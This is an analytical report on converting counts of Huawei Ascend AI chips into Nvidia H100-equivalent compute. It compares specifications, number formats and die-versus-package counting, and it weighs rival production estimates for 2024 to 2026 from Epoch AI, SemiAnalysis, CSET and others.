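# Converting Huawei Ascend chip counts into Nvidia-equivalent compute

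## Why Ascend chips are converted into Nvidia equivalents, and the specifications used

Ascend is the Chinese company Huawei's family of processors for artificial intelligence. Like the graphics processors of the American company Nvidia, which dominate the market, Ascend chips carry out the multiplications and additions that AI models need. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the first large model, the Ascend 910, from 2019. In 2020 the US government cut Huawei off from TSMC, and by late 2022 Huawei had a redesigned chip, the 910B, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could produce. The 910C and the 950 series followed. Because the United States also restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, estimates of China's AI computing power now depend heavily on Huawei's output.

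Chip counts overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, because a current Nvidia chip does several times the work of an Ascend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's output is about a quarter of Nvidia's by count, but less than 4% when Epoch AI converts both totals into a common unit of computing power.

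### The formula and the unit

Converting a mixed stock of chips takes one multiplication for each model and then a sum:

capacity = Σ (number of chips of a model × conversion factor of that model)

conversion factor = Ascend specification ÷ Nvidia specification

The specification can be peak operations per second, memory bandwidth or a chip's score under US export rules, and a measured speed can replace it. The two numbers in the division must describe the same quantity under the same conditions, and many errors come from mismatched pairs.

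Epoch AI converts its 2026 count of 1.5 million Ascend chips into H100 equivalents by comparing operations per second. The count consists of 430,000 units of the 910C and 1,070,000 units of two versions of the newer 950. Huawei's roadmap lists the 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for Nvidia's H100. Each 950 therefore counts as 0.51 H100s, and all of them together as about 540,000. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit rates instead. Huawei's figures for a complete system imply 781 trillion operations per second for each 910C, against 989 trillion for the H100. At that ratio of 0.79, the 910Cs add about 340,000 H100 equivalents, which brings the sum to Epoch AI's published total of 880,000.

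The result depends heavily on the mix of models. The same arithmetic would give about 760,000 Nvidia equivalents if all 1.5 million chips were 950s, and nearly 1.2 million if they were all 910Cs. The newer 950 counts for less on this measure, probably because Huawei shrank the silicon to get more working chips out of SMIC's production lines.

The standard unit here is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing the peak number of dense 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The H100 is mostly a convenient choice. It began shipping in 2022 and was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, so people in the field have a feel for what one can do, but not for a quadrillion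 operations per second. Epoch AI also calculates H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth, so an H100e figure is ambiguous unless the measure is given.

The H100 is now two generations old, and Epoch AI counts Nvidia's 5.9 million chips as 23 million H100e, almost four per chip. Epoch AI therefore uses the B300, which Nvidia released in 2025, to compare individual current chips. The B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and the Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion, so a 950 is worth about 0.15 of a B300. Changing only the reference chip doesn't affect the ratio between two countries' stocks, because it divides both totals by the same number. The ratio can change if the number format also changes, as it does here from 8-bit to 4-bit.

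Nvidia also sells the H100 in more than one form, including a server module (SXM) and a slower plug-in card (PCIe). *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix multiplication, lists the module at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on encrypted computing, lists the card at 756 trillion. Dividing by the card's figure would make one 910C equal to 1.03 H100s. Analysts usually divide by the module's figure, as Epoch AI does.

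These comparisons use paper specifications. Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy for real performance. It expects Ascend chips to fall further below their specifications in use than Nvidia chips do, because Huawei's software is less mature.

### Training, prefill and decode

AI chips do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing huge quantities of data and gradually adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model, and for a language model it has two stages with very different demands.

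In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the tokens (words or pieces of words) are available at once, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next. In the second stage, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the weights again, along with stored intermediate results for the text so far.

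Prefill involves far more arithmetic than decoding for each byte of weights fetched from memory. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, and each token requires one multiplication and one addition with it, so the chip performs about 4,000 operations per byte when processing a 4,000-token prompt but only about one when decoding for a single user. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, as calculated in *SGEMM-cube*. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits single-user decoding and leaves the arithmetic units idle nearly all the time. Operators narrow the gap by decoding for many users together, which uses each fetched weight more than once, but memory bandwidth usually remains the main limit on decoding.

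Huawei has split its current product into two chips that share the same compute silicon but use different memory. Xu (2025) presented both in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's keynote at its annual conference. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, has cheaper and slower memory. The 950DT, for decode and training, has memory two and a half times as fast. A conversion based only on arithmetic speed gives the two chips nearly the same Nvidia equivalent.

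### Number formats, dense and sparse figures

Chipmakers state peak throughput in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second), or in TOPS for integer operations. One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS. A chip's peak throughput depends heavily on how many bits it uses to store each number.

FP16 and BF16 both use sixteen bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes at lower precision. FP8 uses eight bits and, like the 16-bit formats, uses some of them for an exponent, so it can represent both very small and fairly large values. INT8 also uses eight bits but represents evenly spaced whole numbers, so software has to rescale a model's values to fit. FP4 has only sixteen possible values, so in the common variant MXFP4, small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor.

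Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak rate. The H100 goes from 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits to 1,979 at 8 bits, and *AscendFHE* lists one model of the 910B at 295 for 16 bits and 590 for 8 bits. Epoch AI uses this pattern to argue that the choice of format seldom changes the ratio between two chips. Ascend chips are harder to compare with the H100 because they don't all support the same formats. The 910B and 910C have 16-bit formats and INT8 but no FP8. The 950 series adds FP8 and FP4, but the H100 has no FP4. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the company SiliconFlow, argues that INT8 on the 910C can replace FP8 at comparable efficiency. Analysts who accept that can compare the 910C's INT8 rate directly with the H100's FP8 rate.

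Nvidia and its competitor AMD also publish two figures for the same format. The dense figure assumes the chip processes every number in a calculation. The sparse figure assumes half of them are zeros in a regular pattern that the hardware can skip, and it is usually twice as high. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives the example of AMD's MI300X, which has a dense 16-bit peak of 1,307 TFLOPS and a sparse peak of 2,615. Most large models do not contain zeros in the required pattern, so dense figures are the sensible basis for conversion.

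The H100's dense and sparse rates are easy to confuse because 1,979 TFLOPS is both its dense 8-bit rate and its sparse 16-bit rate. Someone who looks up the H100's 16-bit rate, finds 1,979 and divides the 910C's dense 781 TFLOPS by it will get a factor of 0.39, half the correct value.

### Dies, packages and high-bandwidth memory

"Chip" can mean either a die (a single piece of silicon) or a package (the finished device a customer plugs in). Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so they put several in one package. Zuo and colleagues describe the 910C as two identical compute dies packaged with eight stacks of memory. The B300 also has two large compute dies, while the H100 has one.

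Conversion factors normally compare whole packages, but some sources give figures per die. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 379 TFLOPS, 64 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each 910C die. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up part of a language model's calculations, gives bandwidth for both the die (1.6 terabytes per second) and the package (3.2). Mistaking per-die values for those of the whole chip would halve the estimated compute of China's 910C stock.

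The memory in these packages is mostly high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stacks beside the compute dies, on a base layer with thousands of fine wires. This short, wide connection makes HBM fast. HBM capacity determines how much of a model and how many users' conversations a chip can hold, and bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read them. HBM is scarce in China, and Epoch AI regards the shortage as the main near-term limit on Huawei's output.

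Huawei describes the memory in the 950PR as low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI doubts this because the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM in what appears to be a photograph of the chip, and because the bandwidth is half that of the 910C. It suspects the memory is closer to LPDDR, which is used in phones and laptops.

### The specifications

According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B as a chip, so the values in circulation come from analysts. CSET reviewed Huawei's technical documentation and the manuals of more than 20 servers, and found at least four models of the 910B, with 16-bit peaks between 280 and 400 TFLOPS. Three of them have 64 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and the slowest has half of each. Many comparisons use a single value from this range, such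 as the 376 TFLOPS in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

Huawei's best figure for the 910C comes from a system total. Xu said that a system of 384 chips delivers up to 300 PFLOPS, which works out to 781 TFLOPS per chip. Other sources give 752 to 758 TFLOPS. For INT8, Zuo and colleagues report a prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second and an efficiency of 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOPS, which together imply a peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS for the chip.

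Huawei is more open about the 950 series. Xu announced 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4 for both versions. The later white paper, whose figures Lockwood reproduces in an online catalogue of AI processors, divides each version into grades by the number of active processing cores. Only the top grade of the 950DT, with 36 cores, reaches the announced rates.

The products on Huawei's website use lower grades of the chip. The totals in Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* work out to 804 TFLOPS of FP8 for each of eight chips, and those in its *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* work out to 919 for each of 64. Both products use a 950DT with 96 GB of memory, rather than the 144 GB announced. Across all grades, a 950 is worth between 0.41 and 0.52 H100e on FP8, so the common shorthand of "half an H100" is near the top of the range.

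In the table, "est." marks an analyst's estimate or reconstruction, and "calc." marks a value calculated by dividing a published system total, by using a published efficiency figure or, for the B300's 8-bit rate, by doubling the 16-bit rate. Throughput is dense and per package, in TFLOPS, or TOPS for INT8. The H20 is a chip Nvidia weakened to sell in China under the export rules. The H20 and H200 figures are those commonly cited for the standard versions.

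| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | First shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 280–400 (est.) | 590 INT8, for the 910B3 model (est.) | none | 32–64 (est.) | 0.8–1.6 (est.) | 2022–23 (est.) |
| Ascend 910C | 781 (calc.) | about 1,500 INT8 (calc.) | none | 128 | 3.2 | 2024–25 (est.) |
| Ascend 950PR | 425–486 | 804–919 FP8 | 1,561–1,784 | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 | early 2026 |
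| Ascend 950DT | 425–547 | 804–1,034 FP8 | 1,560–2,007 | 96–144 | 4.0 | late 2026 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 FP8 | none | 96 | 4.0 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 989 | 1,979 FP8 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 FP8 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 (est.) | 5,000 FP8 (calc.) | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 2025 |

Some of the dates are uncertain. CSET found the 910B in documents from October 2022 but thinks Huawei hardly marketed it before early 2023. Blablová and Rahman date the 910C to 2024, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* puts its release in the first quarter of 2025. The first card with a 950PR went on sale on 20 March 2026. The first computing cluster to use the 950DT began operating only in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

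The 910C's conversion factor depends on which specification is compared. On peak 16-bit throughput it is 781 ÷ 989, or about 0.8 H100e, and on memory bandwidth it is 3.2 ÷ 3.35, or about 0.95. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 430,000 910C units, which convert to about 340,000 H100e by throughput or about 410,000 by bandwidth. Readers have reason to use the lower number for prefill and the higher one for decode.

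## Counting the chips: dies, packages, shipments and installed stock

Converting Ascend chips into Nvidia-equivalent compute requires a count of finished chips. Huawei does not publish one, so analysts infer it from wafer capacity, memory shipments, customers' orders and people who know the company's plans. These methods count chips at different stages of manufacture, and the count at one stage can be several times the count at another.

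### From wafer to installed chip

Compute dies are made many at a time on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, about 80 dies of the kind in the 910B fit on one wafer. In early 2025, only about 16 of the 80 dies SMIC made on each wafer were fully functional. A 910C needs two dies, so 16 dies make eight pairs. Packaging ruins about a quarter of the pairs, which leaves six finished 910Cs. Multiplying the number of wafers by 80 therefore overstates the number of finished 910Cs by a factor of about 13.

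The dies also need memory. A 910C takes eight stacks of HBM and a 64-gigabyte 910B takes four, and without them good dies sit in storage. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that many of the dies would not become chips because Huawei lacked the HBM.

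Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that rate, a wafer that SMIC starts in June becomes a packaged chip the following February, so one year's wafer capacity is a poor guide to the same year's chip output.

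Finished chips go to customers or stay with Huawei. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report from September 2025, puts the number of 910Cs for sale in 2025 at 200,000, with about 100,000 more for Huawei's own cloud business and possibly some state projects. A count of sales would miss those 100,000, about a third of the total. Shipped chips also have to be installed in servers and data centres before they can compute anything. If Huawei shipped 1.5 million chips evenly over a calendar year and each took three months to be put into use, about 375,000 would still be idle at the end of December.

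### Rival counts for 2024 and 2025

Patel and colleagues give the highest totals, 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI has collected other estimates, including those from the brokerage Bernstein, the Chinese technology site 36kr and the *Financial Times*, and combined them into its own. In the table, "calc." marks a value calculated from the others in the row, with one die per 910B and two per 910C.

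| Source | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 | All Ascends, 2025 | Dies in 2025 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million (calc.) |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | – | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 (calc.) | 1.05 million (calc.) |
| 36kr | 400,000 | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Financial Times* | 200,000 | – | – | – | – | – |
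| Bloomberg | – | – | up to 400,000 (calc.) | 300,000 | up to 700,000 (calc.) | up to 1 million |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | – | – | at most 200,000 | – |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million (calc.) |

Part of the gap between Bloomberg's 300,000 chips and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 arises because Bloomberg's figure covers only the 910C. Bloomberg's sources also gave a figure of up to a million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2025. The 910Cs would use 600,000 of those, at two dies each, leaving enough for 400,000 910Bs. That would bring the total to 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's figure. This total is an upper limit because Bloomberg's die count includes inventory.

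The two highest totals are SemiAnalysis's 805,000 and Epoch AI's 800,000, but the second adds little support to the first. Epoch AI took its 910C figure for 2025 largely from SemiAnalysis, because that firm explains its estimate in far more detail than the others and knows the industry better.

Estimates also change as people pass them on. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's report gives 805,000 for that year. The report also includes a figure of 250,000 to 300,000, but that is a forecast of how many 910Cs Chinese-made memory could support in 2026. McGuire then treats 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier.

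### Why the official figure is so low

The Commerce Department's number comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, who gave it to a congressional hearing on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", which is at most a quarter of SemiAnalysis's total.

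Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which would exclude most Ascends of the time. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that the US government, the chip-analysis firm TechInsights and others found TSMC dies in every 910B and 910C they opened.

Taken literally, though, Epoch AI's explanation makes 200,000 look too high. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis thought the leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, was still a year away from producing HBM in reasonable volume, so very few Ascends can have been entirely Chinese-made, including the memory. The figure fits better as a count of chips with SMIC dies and memory from any source. At six finished 910Cs per wafer, 200,000 chips need about 33,000 wafers a year, or 2,800 a month. CSIS estimated SMIC's output at this level of technology to be 20,000 wafers a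 month, so Huawei would have needed about a seventh of it, which is plausible for a factory that also made Huawei's phone processors.

Huawei's revenue makes 200,000 an unlikely total for all Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware puts the company's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. That would be $37,500 per chip for 200,000 chips, well above the roughly $25,000 that Nvidia received for an average H100 or H200. For 800,000 chips, it would be about $9,400 each. The revenue may include complete servers and networking equipment, which would raise the amount per chip, so it can't be used to choose between totals of 400,000 and 800,000.

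Timing may also explain some of the gap. Kessler spoke in June, and Bloomberg's sources said Huawei raised output meaningfully over the summer. But SemiAnalysis rejects the official figure outright. It argues that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a small share of its capacity, so the two sides probably also disagree about how well SMIC's production lines work.

### Three million dies are not three million chips

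Before SMIC could supply Huawei in volume, Huawei got dies from TSMC by ordering through another Chinese company, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million. A text by CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, refers to them as "nearly three million TSMC-manufactured chips" for the 910B. The description would be fair if Huawei had turned every die into a 910B and lost none on the way. For the 910C, which made up most of the 2025 output, it overstates the number of chips almost threefold:

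| Step | Calculation | 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Count every die as a chip | – | 2.9 million |
| Put two dies in each chip | 2.9 million ÷ 2 | 1.45 million |
| Subtract packaging losses | 1.45 million × 0.75 | 1.09 million |
| Apply the memory limit instead | 13 million stacks × 0.8 ÷ 8 × 0.75 | 0.98 million |

The last row starts from China's stockpile of foreign HBM. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent seven million stacks to China between those dates, and the stockpile from all suppliers reached 13 million. At eight stacks per 910C, SemiAnalysis calculates that this is enough for 1.6 million chips. This estimate assumes Huawei received every stack and wasted none, while Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that failed packages use up memory. With those two corrections,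 memory limits Huawei to slightly fewer 910Cs than the dies do.

The size of the die stock is uncertain. Government officials told CSIS only that it exceeded two million, enough for about 750,000 910Cs after losses. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that 2.9 million dies would make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, but this uses every die and so allows for no losses. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging, about 790,000 would remain.

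The die stock can also be used to check the shipment estimates. The chips that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain about two million dies. If 20 to 25% of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.7 million. TSMC's dies could therefore have covered nearly everything Huawei shipped in those two years, which agrees with what investigators found when they opened Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis's totals do not require SMIC to have made many working dies, so a low official estimate of Chinese production and a high estimate of shipments can both be right.

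### The same trap in Nvidia's figures

Nvidia's count has the same problem. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, reported that number without adjusting it. But Epoch AI points out that a Blackwell package holds two compute dies and that Huang was counting dies, so Nvidia had shipped three million packages outside China. Epoch AI's separate estimate, which divides Nvidia's revenue by typical prices, is about 2.5 million, far closer to three million than to six.

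Specifications and prices for Blackwell normally refer to the package. Multiplying six million by a package's conversion factor would double the estimate of Nvidia's computing power and halve Huawei's apparent share. Nvidia's product names have been ambiguous in the same way. In 2025 it announced a server rack for its next generation, Rubin, as the NVL144, and in 2026 it renamed the rack the NVL72 without changing the number of packages inside.

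### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI arrived at its figure of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 by asking how many chips each source of memory can support.

| Model | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese-made memory other than HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
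| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The 910C figure starts from the 10.4 million memory stacks that Huawei is assumed to have received. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million, including those in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 should work. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced that much of the stockpile in 2025.

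The estimate of smuggled HBM is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI takes two companies that allegedly channel Samsung's memory to China, treats any unusual rise in their revenue as sales of smuggled HBM, and divides that revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends on timing. CXMT's capacity is growing so fast that a forecast for 2026 implies much less memory if it describes the level in December rather than the average for the year. Epoch AI assumes it describes December, and allows five months for wafers to become finished chips. Without these two assumptions, the estimate would be close to a million. Epoch AI also assumes the chips are the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. The same memory would be enough for only about 160,000 of the 144-gigabyte version.

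The 750,000 for the 950PR is a reported production target, so half of the 2026 estimate depends on Huawei meeting its own plan. Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a figure of 1.5 million Ascend shipments, but this is also Huawei's own expectation.

Forecasts from 2025 were mostly lower. SemiAnalysis expected fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, and only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM. That range is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM, although a 950DT needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI forecasts differ mainly because SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then announced the 950PR, which uses slower memory. McGuire assumed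 one million chips in a median case and two million in an aggressive one.

Huawei's plan for 2026, as reported by Bloomberg, included up to 1.6 million dies. These were for 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 units of a new design with four, or 700,000 chips in all. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is more than double that, and the similar die count doesn't confirm it because Epoch AI was counting chips.

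Later news doesn't settle the matter. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. Two weeks later, ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026) that Xu said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huang had already put Nvidia's share of that market at zero, so Xu's statement is consistent with almost any number of Huawei chip sales.

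### Which matters more, the count or the factor?

Taken at face value, the counts for 2025 differ fourfold, from 200,000 to 805,000. The highest conversion factor for the 910C is only about 1.6 times the lowest. The chip's specifications give 0.8 to 0.95 H100e, and tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which CSIS cites, give roughly 0.6 for inference.

If the Commerce Department counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, the comparison changes. Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's totals for 2025 are just 15% apart, less than the spread in conversion factors, so they disagree mainly about the mix. SemiAnalysis's total includes almost twice as many 910Cs as Bernstein's, and a 910C does two to three times as much arithmetic as a 910B.

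The choice of conversion factor can matter more for the 2026 chips than it did for the 910C. A 950DT counts as about half an H100 by 8-bit arithmetic speed but about 1.2 H100s by memory bandwidth. At the speeds Huawei announced, a 950PR counts as about half an H100 by either measure.

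## Converting by peak operations per second, and the effect of number format

Most published conversions of Ascend chips compare peak operations per second. Epoch AI considers this the most useful single measure because an AI chip's basic purpose is to do arithmetic. Dividing the 910C's peak by the H100's can give 0.79 or 0.39, depending on the number formats the analyst uses. The same choice determines whether Huawei's newer 950 counts as more or less compute than the 910C.

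### Epoch AI's 8-bit method

Epoch AI divides a chip's highest dense 8-bit rate, integer or floating-point, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. It chose 8-bit rates because it understands that 8-bit formats are now common in inference and in training at the major AI labs.

The H100's peak rate is well known, but the Ascend rates are not. Epoch AI found that the most commonly quoted 16-bit rates are 320 TFLOPS for the 910B and 800 TFLOPS for the 910C, though the 800 figure may be rounded. Epoch AI therefore runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each chip from a range and calculates the total. It reports the median total and the interval that contains 90% of the totals.

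To get from 16 bits to 8, Epoch AI doubles the rates:

| Chip | 16-bit range (TFLOPS) | INT8 range (TOPS) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 |
| 910C | 780–800 | about 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 |

When the simulation also includes uncertainty about chip counts, it gives 180,000 H100e for the Ascends of 2024, with an interval from 130,000 to 240,000. For 2025 it gives 530,000, with an interval from 450,000 to 620,000. The 2024 interval is proportionally wider (its top is 1.8 times its bottom, compared with 1.4 times for 2025), partly because most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, whose specifications vary far more.

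There is good evidence that the 910B's peak operations per second double from 16-bit to INT8. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training models that handle both images and text on Ascend chips, lists 400 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 800 TOPS in INT8 for the fastest 910B version, and 376 TFLOPS and 752 TOPS for the next fastest. Epoch AI found no published INT8 figure for the 910C and assumed the same ratio.

The design of the chips makes this assumption reasonable. According to TechInsights, each core of the original Ascend 910 has 4,096 arithmetic units, and each unit can do either one 16-bit multiplication and addition or two 8-bit ones per clock cycle. Huawei's engineers also seem to use a figure close to Epoch AI's. Zuo and colleagues report a decode speed of 1,943 tokens per second at an efficiency of 1.29 tokens per second per TFLOPS, which implies a peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS, at the bottom of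 Epoch AI's range. Their prefill results imply the same peak.

Doubling the 16-bit rate to estimate the 8-bit rate may not work for every Chinese chip. For the Siyuan 590, made by Huawei's competitor Cambricon, Epoch AI uses a reported INT8 rate of 512 TOPS, which gives 0.26 H100e. Other reports give 345 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and dividing that by the H100's 989 TFLOPS gives 0.35. Either one of the reports is wrong or the chip runs only about 50% faster at INT8 than at 16 bits. An analyst who had only the 16-bit figure and doubled it would get a result about a third higher than Epoch AI's.

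### Why the published 910B and 910C figures differ

CSET reconstructed the 910B's rates from the number of active cores, the clock speed and the work each core does per cycle:

peak TFLOPS = 8,704 operations per cycle per core × active cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

The 910B models have 20 to 25 active cores and run at different clock speeds. The first-generation 910 had 30 to 32 active cores. CSET suggests the number may have dropped because SMIC's production lines left so many defects that Huawei could activate only some of the cores on each die, or because Huawei designed a die with fewer cores to fit more dies on a wafer.

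Reputable sources give different rates for the same chip because some count all 8,704 operations that a core performs per cycle, while others count only the 8,192 performed by its matrix unit. The matrix unit does the large multiplications that dominate AI work, and it contains the 4,096 arithmetic units that TechInsights describes, each performing two operations per cycle. The other 512 operations come from the core's two vector units, which process lists of numbers element by element. For a 910B with 20 cores, Xue and colleagues count only the matrix units and get 294.9 TFLOPS, whereas CSET counts both kinds and gets 313. The difference of 18.4 TFLOPS is twice the 9.2 that Xue and colleagues list for the vector units at 32 bits.

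The same arithmetic reproduces most of the figures in circulation. In the table, "inf." marks a core count or clock speed inferred from the published rate, and all rates are in 16-bit TFLOPS.

| Chip | Active cores | Clock (GHz) | Matrix units only | Matrix and vector units | Published rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B4 | 20 | 1.65 | 270 | 287 | 280 |
| 910B3 | 20 | 1.80 | 295 | 313 | 295, 313 |
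| 910B2 | 24 (inf.) | 1.80 | 354 | 376 | 376 |
| 910B1 | 25 | 1.85 (inf.) | 379 | 403 | 400 |
| 910C with 48 cores | 48 | 1.80 (inf.) | 708 | 752 | 752 |
| 910C with 50 cores | 50 | 1.85 (inf.) | 758 | 805 | 758, 800 |

Huawei's documents give the 910B3's clock speed as 1.65 GHz, but that would make the chip identical to the slower 910B4, so CSET concluded that the correct figure is 1.8 GHz. The 294.9 TFLOPS that Xue and colleagues report supports CSET's figure, because 20 cores reach that rate only at 1.8 GHz.

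For the 910C, sources disagree about the number of cores as well as which units to count. Zuo and colleagues describe 24 matrix cores on each of the two dies, and Xue and colleagues list 25. Huawei may have sold both versions. Its system total is consistent with either, since 384 chips would deliver 289 PFLOPS at 752 TFLOPS each and 309 PFLOPS at 805 TFLOPS each, and Huawei could have rounded either total to 300.

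CSET saw early documents that listed 50 cores for the 910C and later ones that listed 24, and inferred that Huawei had cut the chip back to the level of a 910B. The description by Zuo and colleagues suggests that the later documents may instead have counted the cores on only one die. If so, an analyst who relied on the figure of 24 would have underestimated the chip's computing power by half.

An analyst should probably leave out the vector units when comparing Ascend chips with the H100, because Nvidia's 989 TFLOPS figure covers only the H100's tensor cores, which correspond to Huawei's matrix units. Leaving them out lowers every Ascend factor at 16 bits by about 6%. The 910C's factor falls from 0.76 to 0.81 H100e with the vector units to 0.72 to 0.77 without them. Epoch AI's range of 780 to 800 TFLOPS is too narrow to cover this disagreement.

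For the 910B, the choice of model matters much more than the choice of units. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* uses 400 TFLOPS ± 6% and attributes the figure to a physical teardown by CSET. But CSET worked from technical documents, and 400 is its figure for only the fastest model; the slowest is 30% lower.

Counting the vector units also made the 910B look like a bigger advance than it was. Huawei rated the best first-generation 910 at 320 TFLOPS and the best 910B at 400. CSET attributes 40 of the additional 80 TFLOPS to a higher clock speed and 20 to a second vector unit in each core. The other 20 appear because Huawei counted the vector units in the 910B's rating but not in the 910's. Counted the same way, the 910 would have reached 340 TFLOPS, so the real gain is 60 TFLOPS.

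CSET's split doesn't quite fit its own formula, in which vector units contribute about 24 of the 910B's 400 TFLOPS rather than 40, so the real share of the gain may be somewhat more than three quarters. Either way, the 910B appeared three years after its predecessor and was only about 1.2 times as fast, while Nvidia tripled its 16-bit rate between the A100 and the H100.

### INT8 is not FP8

Epoch AI divides the 910C's INT8 rate by a number usually quoted as the H100's FP8 rate. The H100 runs INT8 at the same speed as FP8. *MindVL* lists 1,979 INT8 TOPS for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same arithmetic speed. The division therefore compares integer rates correctly, but it is a fair comparison with FP8 only if INT8 can be used for the same work.

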